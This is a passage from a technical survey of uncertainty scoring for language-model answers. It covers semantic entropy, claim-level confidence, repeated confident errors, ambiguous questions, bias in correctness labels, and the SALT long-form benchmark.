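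$$-\sum_{\alpha}\frac{g_\alpha}{V}\log_2\frac{V_\alpha}{V_{\alpha^-}}$$

Here, *g<sub>α</sub>* is the number of links that cross the group's boundary, *V<sub>α</sub>* is the number of link ends inside the group, *V<sub>α⁻</sub>* is the number inside the next larger group, and *V* is the number in the whole network.

The formula can give a better-supported claim a higher score, although Zhao and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of consistent support. Suppose all five sampled answers support claim A and only one supports claim B. With no grouping, A scores 0.53 and B scores 0.30, so the better-supported claim appears less certain. If B and the answer that supports it form one group and everything else forms another, A still scores higher, at 0.39 to B's 0.30. A developer should therefore check on labelled claims whether low or high scores indicate support before relying on them. SeSE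 outperformed other methods across 24 combinations of model and dataset, but only four of these involved long answers.

### Scoring each statement during writing

LoVeC (long-form verbalised confidence) trains the model to write a confidence score after each statement as it composes the answer, so it needs no resampling. For an answer with 30 claims, this adds about 30 numbers, whereas the question method requires hundreds of generations.

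The training requires access to the model and a way to judge every statement in the training answers. Prompting alone gives weaker results than measuring support from samples. When Bouchard and colleagues asked models without this training to rate each claim on a scale of six phrases, the average AUROC was 0.64 on biographies. Scoring during writing also risks bias from the model's own earlier statements, which it reads before giving each score. If it has already called Rory Byrne an architect, it may rate a claim that he won an architecture prize as plausible.

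### From claim scores to a score for the answer

Some uses still need one number per answer, such as deciding which of several reports a person should review first. Bouchard and colleagues compared four ways to combine the claim scores and found that a plain average usually tracked the share of correct claims best. Taking the lowest score reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The lowest score may still be the right choice if one false claim would make the whole answer unusable, because the share of correct claims is then the wrong target.

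The score that works best for individual claims is not always the best one to average over a whole answer. On biographies, averaged entailment had a mean correlation of 0.67 with the share of correct claims, compared with 0.47 for non-contradiction. On science and geography, the correlations were 0.27 for entailment and 0.43 for non-contradiction. These topics had the longest Wikipedia articles, so the models could probably state many facts about each, and differences between samples may reflect which facts each one included. Entailment penalises an accurate claim when other samples omit it, which may explain the reversal.

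A program can also delete the doubtful claims and have a model rewrite the answer from the rest, a method called uncertainty-aware decoding. Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, that removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. Readers can't tell from the new text what the program removed, so Bouchard and colleagues recommend keeping the original answer and all the claim scores available.

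### How splitting goes wrong

All the claim-level methods depend on the claim extraction step. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the original text, and the extraction had missed three others. Lost context was more common, affecting 13 claims. A claim such as "He joined the firm in 1990" is useless by itself because neither an entailment model nor a person answering a question can identify "he".

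Extraction can also leave several facts in one claim. Bakman and colleagues run a second splitting step to prevent this, but one claim that remained after both steps was that an injury forced the actor Andrew Shue to retire from professional soccer in 1994. This combines an injury, the reason for his retirement and a date. A sampled answer has to confirm all three to entail the claim, so a merged claim tends to get less support than its parts would. But if the only question is about the date, consistent answers would make the whole claim look reliable even if the injury were invented.

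Splitting an answer too finely can produce claims that overlap. One of the examples in Bouchard and colleagues' extraction prompt turns a single statement about the astronaut Michael Collins into three claims: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this role on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. An average over these claims counts much of the same information three times.

Very small claims are also hard to turn into questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and disagreement among them does not indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one correct answer, but the question contains that answer. The full sentence lists all five professions, so it can be turned into a better question,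 "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" This may be why new questions worked better for sentences than for claims.

A question that contains the claim can make a false claim look certain, because a model that tends to agree will say yes every time. The prompt that Bakman and colleagues use to generate questions includes an example of this kind, "Did stock market speculation contribute to the Great Depression?", for a claim that it did. Farquhar and colleagues used a prompt that forbids yes-or-no questions, but still found that the difficulty of writing well-targeted questions was the main source of errors in their method. A developer should read a sample of the generated questions before trusting the scores, and can have the program discard any that begin with "did" or "was" or that repeat a date or figure from the claim.

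## Errors and ambiguities that these scores miss

Discrete semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten samples mean the same thing, even if they are all wrong. A better entailment model can't change this, because the answers do mean the same thing. More samples help only if the model sometimes gives another answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.8, that answer will appear in all ten samples 11% of the time, but almost never in all of forty samples. At a probability of 0.99, this happens 90% of the time with ten samples and 67% of the time with forty.

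Disagreement between sampled answers can also be misleading. A model asked to name a moon of Jupiter may give a different correct answer each time.

### How often models repeat an error

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They kept trivia questions and search queries that the model answered correctly six times out of six, then put a short story before each question. In one story, a child wants help with a school project, and in the other, a student is trying to pass a test. The model now got some answers wrong, and 10% to 40% of those wrong answers exceeded the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This happened with both token probability and semantic entropy as the measure of certainty.

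The two stories produced confident errors on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the two sets of errors had a Jaccard similarity (the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.28, compared with 0.05 for randomly selected sets of errors of the same size.

The range of 10% to 40% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the stories were designed to cause errors. The experiment also leaves out questions about which the model has learned something false, and these could produce many of the repeated errors in practice.

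Later work counts repeated errors directly. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of Llama-3-8B's wrong answers to reading-comprehension questions were identical in all ten samples. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports the share of wrong answers whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning, which ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. These shares should be higher than the first paper's because samples can have the same meaning without having the same wording. The figure for summaries may also include samples that differed in a detail the grouping missed. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that the same prompt can lead one model to repeat an error and another to vary it.

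Larger models don't seem to make fewer repeated errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as repeated if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all meant the same as the greedy answer. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as model size increased, but the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors, which may be one reason agreement worked so poorly for DeepSeek-V3 on trivia.

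### Signals that still detect repeated errors

Tan and colleagues then built separate test sets for the two kinds of error and included correct answers in each set. The table averages their AUROCs over two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ, and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
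| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy follows from how the researchers selected the errors. If every selected error and 90% of the correct answers have zero entropy, the errors tie with those answers and rank as more certain than the other 10%. A tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUROC is 0.45.

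The other scores are more informative. P(True) was above 0.5 in all eight tests, ranging from 0.53 to 0.75. This fits Meyer and colleagues' small test, in which stated confidence ranked answers well even though several of the errors recurred in every sample. Token probabilities help less. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that when all the samples agreed, the median token uncertainty was still higher for wrong answers on six of seven datasets, but the values for right and wrong answers may still overlap heavily.

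The best signal came from a second model. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues ran the question and the first model's answer through a second model, trained a probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two models' probe scores. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, its own probe had an AUROC of 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 0.874, and the two together had 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight for the first model's probe was zero. Most of the gain therefore came from the larger model's probe, and combining the two added little. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but it requires access to the hidden states and a set of labelled answers for training.

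Rewording the question can expose some repeated errors without a second model. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested answered correctly without the story. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that at least one rewording corrects from errors that persist in every version. It calls the persistent errors confabulations, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the term. If each sample is drawn from a different wording, the samples should disagree for the first kind of error but not for the second.

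### When a question has several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why entropy works on ordinary trivia questions and why it stops working when several answers are right. They compare the model's distribution over meanings, *p*, with a true distribution, *p*\*:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)=H(p^*)+\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true answers, which more knowledge can't reduce. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If there is only one right answer, the first term is zero and the second is −ln *p* of that answer. High entropy is then a reliable warning, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give most of it to the right answer.

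This no longer holds when a question has several right answers. One of the researchers' questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and the true distribution of answers is 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. The table compares three invented models. The divergences follow the researchers' rule of assigning a probability of 0.01 to any right answer missing from the samples.

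| Model | Answers | Entropy | Chance of a right answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | Heat 0.35, fuel 0.36, oxygen 0.29 | 1.09 | 100% | 0 |
| Ignorant | Carbon 0.35, nitrogen 0.36, smoke 0.29 | 1.09 | 0% | 3.51 |
| Always the same | Oxygen 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 2.18 |

A model whose probabilities match the true distribution of answers can have the same entropy as one whose probabilities are wrong, so no entropy threshold, or any other formula that uses only the model's probabilities, can distinguish them. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution a model gives over *K* answers, the true distribution could be identical, which makes the divergence between them zero, or could lie entirely on the answer to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which makes the divergence at least ln *K*. Distinguishing these cases requires information from outside the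 model's distribution, such as whether the question allows several answers.

Testing this required questions with known answer probabilities. MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* add these probabilities to 468 and 2,553 questions from two existing sets of questions with several answers, MAQA and AmbigQA. The probabilities come from counting how often each answer appears together with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, with an entailment model checking that each passage states the fact. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna give probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

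The researchers compared pairs of questions and measured how often the one with the higher uncertainty score also had the larger divergence. Guessing would score 0.5. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\* and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*. Disagreement among three different models, often considered a better measure of missing knowledge, scored at least 0.85 on TriviaQA but about 0.5 on MAQA\*. Probes on the hidden states did slightly better on MAQA\*, at 0.56 to 0.65. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the uncertainty scores ranked questions worse than chance.

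Semantic entropy also became less useful as models improved. On MAQA\*, it scored 0.69 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 0.52 for the largest. The smallest model often lacked knowledge of any of the answers and its guesses varied widely, so high entropy indicated missing knowledge. The larger models' answer distributions were closer to the true ones, so their high entropy more often reflected ambiguity in the question.

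However, the divergence measures how far a model's answers are from the true distribution, so these results don't show that entropy fails to find wrong answers. In the table above, the model that always answers "oxygen" is never wrong, yet its divergence is 2.18. Many instruction-tuned models behave this way, and Tomov and colleagues treat this as a fault. The true distribution is also debatable. How often Wikipedia mentions Elsa affects what a model learns, but a user who asked for one princess has no reason to want Elsa two thirds of the time.

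### Several answers and unclear questions compared

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) judged answers as right or wrong, using 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third leaves out a detail that the model needs, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification. GPT-5 drafted the questions and human annotators checked them.

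They tested 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1, and measured PRR up to a rejection rate of 75%. The table gives averages over the models.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, from samples | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
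| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every score did worse on questions that didn't have just one right answer. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with agreement among samples, performed best on single-answer questions but lost its lead on the other types. The performance of stated confidence fell the most on questions with several right answers, though it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 and collapsed for Llama-3.3-70B.

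Questions with several right answers and unclear questions cause opposite errors. If *N* right answers are equally likely and the model gives no others, each has a probability of 1/*N* and a negative log-probability of ln *N*, so correct answers look uncertain. Unclear questions look too certain because the models almost never responded with a clarifying question. They usually answered one interpretation, with lower uncertainty than on questions they got wrong. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because a stricter threshold that catches more unclear questions will also reject more correct answers to questions that have several.

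Semantic entropy's PRR of 0.429 on questions with several right answers is still far above the zero expected from random rejection, whereas its ranking on MAQA\* was close to chance. Both studies drew questions from MAQA, but their results are compatible. Tomov and colleagues tested whether a score shows how closely the model matches a distribution, while Goloburda and colleagues tested whether it finds wrong answers. Most applications need to find wrong answers, and the scores remain useful for that, though they are less accurate when a question has several right answers.

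A system that receives all three types of question should try to identify the type before it acts on a score. High entropy may be uninformative when the user asks for any example. If a question is unclear, the system should ask for clarification even if all the samples agree.

### Are these methods only clustering?

Clustering means sorting items into groups by their similarity, with no labels to show which grouping is right. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that most uncertainty scores for language models do nothing more than this. Their argument has three premises:

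1. The main methods cluster the model's outputs or its internal states.
2. Clustering measures how consistent these are with one another.
3. Consistent answers can be wrong.

Some researchers conclude that these scores can't distinguish knowledge from a confident error and may give a false sense of safety. They recommend training and testing the scores against correct answers and checking individual claims against outside sources.

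The first premise clearly holds for semantic entropy and EigV, which both depend on how the answers fall into groups. Chen and colleagues exclude token entropy, perplexity, model ensembles, and classifiers trained on correctness labels.

They do include P(True), but the premise is weak for this score. As they acknowledge, P(True) doesn't compare several answers. Their evidence is a plot of Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states in which answers with high P(True) lie apart from those with low P(True). But a model computes the probability of "True" from its hidden states, so states that produce high and low values will tend to lie apart whatever the score measures. A classifier trained on correct labels could produce the same picture. The repeated errors are a better test. Semantic entropy could not detect them, but P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.66 on them, so it must contain some information that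 agreement between answers lacks.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much three scores agree on which questions are most uncertain. They took the top 10%, 20% and 30% of questions by each score on QASC, a set of school science questions, and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of lists. As a baseline, two random lists that each contain a share *q* of the questions would have about *q*² of all the questions in common and cover about 2*q* − *q*² between them, so their expected similarity is about *q*/(2 − *q*).

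| Pair of scores | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and EigV | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.266 |
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 0.159 | 0.229 |
| EigV and P(True) | 0.224 | 0.319 | 0.404 |
| Two random lists | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.176 |

For semantic entropy and P(True), the similarity of 0.080 means that about 15% of the questions on one top-tenth list are also on the other, compared with 10% by chance. A developer who switched scores would therefore send a reviewer mostly different questions.

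Chen and colleagues take this disagreement as a sign that the scores are unreliable. It also counts against their first premise, because if all three scores measured the same consistency, their lists should overlap much more. EigV agrees more with P(True) than with semantic entropy, even though EigV and semantic entropy both group sampled answers and so should agree best. These results come from one model and one question set, so they can't show which scores generally agree most.

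The second and third premises are sound for scores based on agreement, and Farquhar and colleagues had already said that semantic entropy is limited to errors that vary between samples. The strongest objection is that consistency still predicts correctness in many experiments. Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate the averages and that the dangerous errors are the ones the scores miss.

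A score can be useful and still miss many errors. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its ten samples per question all agree for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. A score that records only whether the samples all agree then has an AUROC of 0.80. Accuracy is 92% among the 780 answers with full agreement, compared with 80% overall, so the score is useful. But those 780 include 60 of the 200 errors, and no threshold on this score can separate them from the 720 right answers.

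A second result from Tomov and colleagues shows that the link between consistency and correctness depends on the average negative log-probability of the right answer. Suppose each question has one right answer, and on 80% of the questions the entropy is below 0.325, which means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, and its negative log-probability is at least 2.3. If the average over all questions is 0.3, this can happen on at most 13% of them, so the most probable answer must be right on at least 84% of the low-entropy questions. If the average is 1.0, the guarantee drops to 46%. Developers can calculate that average only from questions with known answers, so they have to measure how far to trust agreement for each model and type of question.

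## Testing whether a score predicts errors

To measure how well a score predicts errors, an evaluator has a model answer a set of questions, labels each answer right or wrong, and compares the labels with the scores, usually by AUROC. Most published tests use short factual questions. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) lists 14 earlier papers, 11 of which used question answering.

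Most problems with these tests start when answers are labelled right or wrong. The reference answers in these question sets are mostly one or two words long, but a model may reply with a whole sentence, so a program has to check whether the two match.

### Matching an answer to the reference

A common rule counts shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that turn up in the answer, and the F1 score combines them:

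$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "March 1932".

| Answer | Correct? | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1932 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The bridge opened in March 1932 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| It opened to traffic in March 1932 after eight years of work | Yes | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| March 1933 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No F1 cut-off labels all four answers correctly, because the wrong answer scores higher than the longest right one. Recall alone would label them correctly, but it would also accept "March 1932 or March 1933".

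Published tests have used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for this kind of rule. The choice can change which method performs best, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues' two versions of log-probability. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) found similar inconsistencies across cut-offs for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Asking a language model to judge the match avoids the cut-off but introduces randomness. *MCQA-Eval* (2025) shows that the same judge can change its verdict on the same answer, and that adding noise to the labels can change the ranking of the methods under test.

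### Random errors and shared biases

Labelling errors that have nothing to do with the score pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula for this case, which simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(\text{true AUROC}-0.5)(a+b-1)$$

Here *a* is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of answers at random. If half of the answers are right, *a* and *b* are both 0.9, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If 90% are right, it is measured as 0.65, because half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. The same judge therefore lowers the measured AUROC more when the model is more accurate. With enough questions the methods stay in the correct order,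 but the gaps between them shrink. In the 90% case, a true difference of 0.05 becomes 0.02.

Labelling errors that correlate with the score are worse than random ones, because they can change the ranking of the methods however many questions there are. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each are right. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so a score that treats long answers as uncertain has an AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labelling rule marks 20 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong. Only 10% of the 200 answers are mislabelled, but the AUROC of length rises to 0.60.

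Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they tested eight scores with seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect, on four models and four question sets. When they labelled answers by word overlap or embedding similarity, answer length was competitive with actual uncertainty methods at predicting errors. When a language model judged the answers, length ranked last. The bias also improves the measured performance of published scores that depend on length, such as sequence probability and the versions of semantic entropy that use it.

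To find out which correctness labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four annotators check each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. The labels from judge models agreed best with the annotators, and the researchers recommend using a judge where possible, after checking it against human labels on the task at hand. The annotators compared each answer with the reference and were told to ignore their own knowledge, so high agreement shows that a judge matches answers to references well, but not that the references are true or up to date.

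A judge can also share a bias with a score. If the same model supplies P(True) and labels the answers, a misconception can lead it to give its own wrong answer a high P(True) and label it correct, which raises the measured AUROC. Santilli and colleagues suggest that judges' labels and stated confidence may both depend on an answer's vocabulary or style. Such a bias is harder to detect than one based on length.

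### Several judges, exact tasks and Elo ratings

Researchers can make a score look better by choosing labels that favour it. For each of 14 scores, Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the labelling method that gave the best result. Perplexity was among the top three scores in 13% of the tests when they averaged over several judges, and in 44% with the most favourable labels. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. By chance, a score would be in the top three 21% of the time, so length did fairly well even when averaged over judges, unlike in Santilli and colleagues' tests. Some of length's predictive power may be real, since a model may write more when its uncertainty is high.

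Their main remedy is to use several judge models with several prompts. The evaluator computes a separate AUROC from each judge's labels and then averages:

$$\overline{\text{AUROC}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{AUROC}_k$$

With one judge, the standard deviation of the result reached 0.04, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence, which is as large as many published differences between methods. Averaging four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further. Averaging does not remove errors that all the judges share, such as accepting the same false answer, and the standard deviation does not reflect those errors.

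Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can mark exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues chose programming problems with unit tests and writing tasks with strict constraints on the text. On the writing tasks, judge models mostly failed to rank the methods as exact marking did, and only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt came close. A text can meet every constraint but mean something completely different from the reference, so a judge that compares meanings rejects it.

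Some tests don't require marking answers as right or wrong. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for unanswerable questions than for ordinary ones. Another shuffles more and more of the words in a passage and checks whether the score rises. These tests show whether a score responds to bad input, which is related to but different from whether it detects wrong answers.

To combine so many tests, they borrowed the Elo rating from chess. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two methods, which the method with the better result wins. The ratings *R* translate into a chance of winning:

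$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points in rating corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. The rating allows comparison of methods that different researchers tested on different but overlapping sets of tasks. However, a win by 0.001 in AUROC counts as much as a win by 0.2, so a method can earn a high rating even if its advantage is negligible.

No method was best in every setting. Simple scores such as the log-probability of the most likely answer were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering. Dividing by length hurt performance in nearly every test except the one with shuffled words, and weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning usually hurt it too. P(True) did not excel at any task.

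### What ECE and AUROC leave out

Even with perfect labels, a constant confidence can have a better ECE than one that helps separate right answers from wrong ones. This is easy to miss when the model is accurate. Suppose two models each answer 930 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. The second gives 0.9 to 900 answers, of which 890 are right, and 0.5 to the other 100, of which 40 are right.

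| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Errors found by checking the 100 least certain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every answer | 0.02 | 0.50 | 7, by chance |
| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 60 of 70 |

The constant confidence has the better ECE only because the model's accuracy happens to be close to 0.95. Müller and colleagues show two real results with the same problem. In the first, correctness clearly rises with confidence. The plot of the second shows no meaningful relationship between them, yet the second result has a lower ECE and only a slightly worse AUROC.

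An evaluator can also lower ECE by sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* that this can change the order of the answers. All the answers within a bin become tied, and if a bin of higher scores has lower accuracy than a bin of lower scores, the two bins swap places in the ranking.

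Because easy cases can dominate AUROC, Chen and colleagues propose reporting the share of errors a score flags while flagging fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Although the model with two confidence values has an AUROC of 0.91, its score flags no errors under that limit, because flagging its low-confidence answers would also flag 4% of the right ones. Among 930 right answers, 0.1% is less than one answer, so a usable test would need many thousands.

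### A benchmark with exact long answers

Long answers are even harder to label, since a program has to split the text into claims before it can check any of them. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids both steps with a benchmark called SALT (single-answer atomic long-form target). A program writes each problem and computes its only correct answer, so new problems are practically unlimited and a model can't have memorised them.

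| Task | What the model has to write | Prompts | Average units per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 13 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 400 | 21 |
| Matrix multiplication | The entries of the product | 300 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix multiplied by every entry of another | 300 | 29 |
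| DNA translation | The complement of each part of a DNA sequence | 300 | 97 |
| Word collection | All the words of one category in a passage, in order | 300 | 20 |

A unit is the smallest meaningful part, such as one number in a matrix. The benchmark can also score whole lines, such as a row. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, from Qwen models with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran two further tasks, mazes and grid puzzles, on fewer models and excluded those tasks from the main results.

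A unit is correct only if it exactly matches the unit at the same position in the reference. Suppose the right answer is "red blue green black" and the model leaves out "blue". The words "green" and "black" each come one place too early, so both count as wrong. Amit and colleagues also tried an algorithm that realigns the two sequences, which raised accuracy, especially in the logic task. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is still a mistake.

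### Ranking within one answer

An AUROC that pools the parts of many answers can't show whether a score picks out the doubtful parts of any one answer. Suppose a model writes two answers of ten parts each. In the first, nine parts are right, and all ten have a confidence of 0.9. In the second, one part is right, and all ten have a confidence of 0.3. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, but within either answer the score is no better than guessing. The same thing can happen with biographies, where a score may only separate well-known people from obscure ones.

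SALT reports AUROC both pooled across answers and within single answers. Within single answers, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 for individual units. Even the pooled ranking was significantly worse for units than for lines. The gap was small for DNA and much larger for word collection, and Amit and colleagues do not claim to explain it fully. The strict matching rule may contribute, because after an omission it can count a word as wrong only because of its position. The model can be rightly confident in such a word, and no confidence score could be expected to detect that it will be marked wrong.

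Scores computed from the answer's token probabilities did significantly better than self-reported confidence, including P(True), at both calibration and ranking. The sum of the log-probabilities in a unit gave the best ranking. Several scores were about equally well calibrated, with the highest token probability in the unit slightly ahead.

The comparison put self-reported confidence at a disadvantage. The model either had to rate all the units of its answer in one prompt or gave a single rating that the program copied to every unit, and a copied rating can't rank units within an answer. Amit and colleagues did not test agreement among samples or probes on hidden states, so SALT does not show whether those would find errors within an answer any better.

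Amit and colleagues also compared ways of mapping the scores to probabilities. Replacing each score with the accuracy of the answers in its bin gave the lowest ECE but made the ranking worse, which is the side effect that Vashurin and colleagues describe.

### How early mistakes spread

Accuracy in SALT fell as answers went on, and mistakes were more likely after earlier mistakes. Once 15% of the earlier units were wrong, the next unit was right only about half the time. This doesn't prove that one error causes another, because hard prompts produce many errors anyway, and a single omission can make every later unit count as wrong.

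To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the models' own answers in the DNA task. They kept the prompt, introduced errors into some earlier units or corrected existing ones, and had the model write the next unit again. Each edit replaced one unit with another, so the positions did not change. Introducing errors lowered the chance of a correct next unit by 23 percentage points on average, while correcting errors raised it by 12. The state of the whole answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten units.

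Each unit in the DNA task depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake gives the model no logical reason to make another. The model apparently imitates what it has already written. Errors might spread more easily in prose, where one claim often builds on another, as in the invented biography of the architect Rory Byrne. However, the errors edited into the output were random, and a model's own errors may have different effects.

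Longer answers also did worse when the share of earlier mistakes was the same, but the decline levelled off, with about 95% of it occurring within the first 67 units. Answer length was not part of the intervention, so this result is only a correlation.

Confidence did not fall as much as accuracy over the course of an answer. The calibration error of the raw average token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to more than 0.5 near the end. Developers who score parts of long answers should therefore check calibration separately for early and late parts, because a single mapping for all positions could underestimate accuracy at the start and overestimate it at the end.

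### What reasoning does to the ranking

Amit and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of the same design and size. Reasoning raised precision, the share of written units that are correct, by 78.2% and reduced ECE by 60.8%, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so a precision of 0.40 would rise to 0.71, and an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to 0.575, most of the way to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

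The appendix reports a much smaller loss in AUROC, with a median fall of about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, and 11.6% for reasoning models with the same prompt. A fall of 5% would lower an AUROC of 0.75 only to 0.71. The median gain in precision is again about 78%, but the median reduction in ECE is about 16%. A few models with very large changes could account for the difference. The direction of the trade-off is better established than its size.

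AUROC can fall even when the number of confident errors stays the same. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 units right, all with high confidence, and 400 wrong, 300 with low confidence and 100 with high confidence. Its AUROC is 0.875. If reasoning corrects the 300 low-confidence errors and makes the model highly confident in those units, the AUROC drops to 0.5, although there are still 100 confident errors. Some of the decline in SALT may have occurred because reasoning fixed the errors that were easiest to detect.

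Other work finds that reasoning improves confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with their ordinary counterparts on six question sets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for the ordinary GLM-4. (The printed results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, are identical in every column, so one set may be a copying error.)

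The two studies agree about ECE but measure different things when it comes to ranking:

| | SALT | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | Units and lines of a long exact answer | One short or multiple-choice answer |
| Main type of score | Token probabilities in the final answer | Confidence that the model states after reasoning about it |
| Effect of reasoning on AUROC | Lower | Higher in most comparisons |

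The type of score could explain much of the conflict. Token probabilities in the final answer leave out most of the uncertainty in the reasoning before it, but the doubts and rejected alternatives are still in the text, and the model can use them when it states its confidence. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that the stated confidence of reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as the reasoning went on, and that calibration got worse when they removed steps such as exploring alternatives. Scoring the same long answers with both token probabilities and stated confidence would test this explanation directly.

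The studies also explain the better ECE differently. Amit and colleagues attribute it entirely to higher accuracy, with no separate effect of reasoning. On one of Yoon and colleagues' question sets, however, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but still had better ECE and AUROC. SALT's explanation also rests on a straight-line fit between precision and ECE, although the benchmark's data form a V. Among models with a precision above 0.6, ECE rose with precision, so the explanation is doubtful for the most accurate models.

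### From exact answers to open prose

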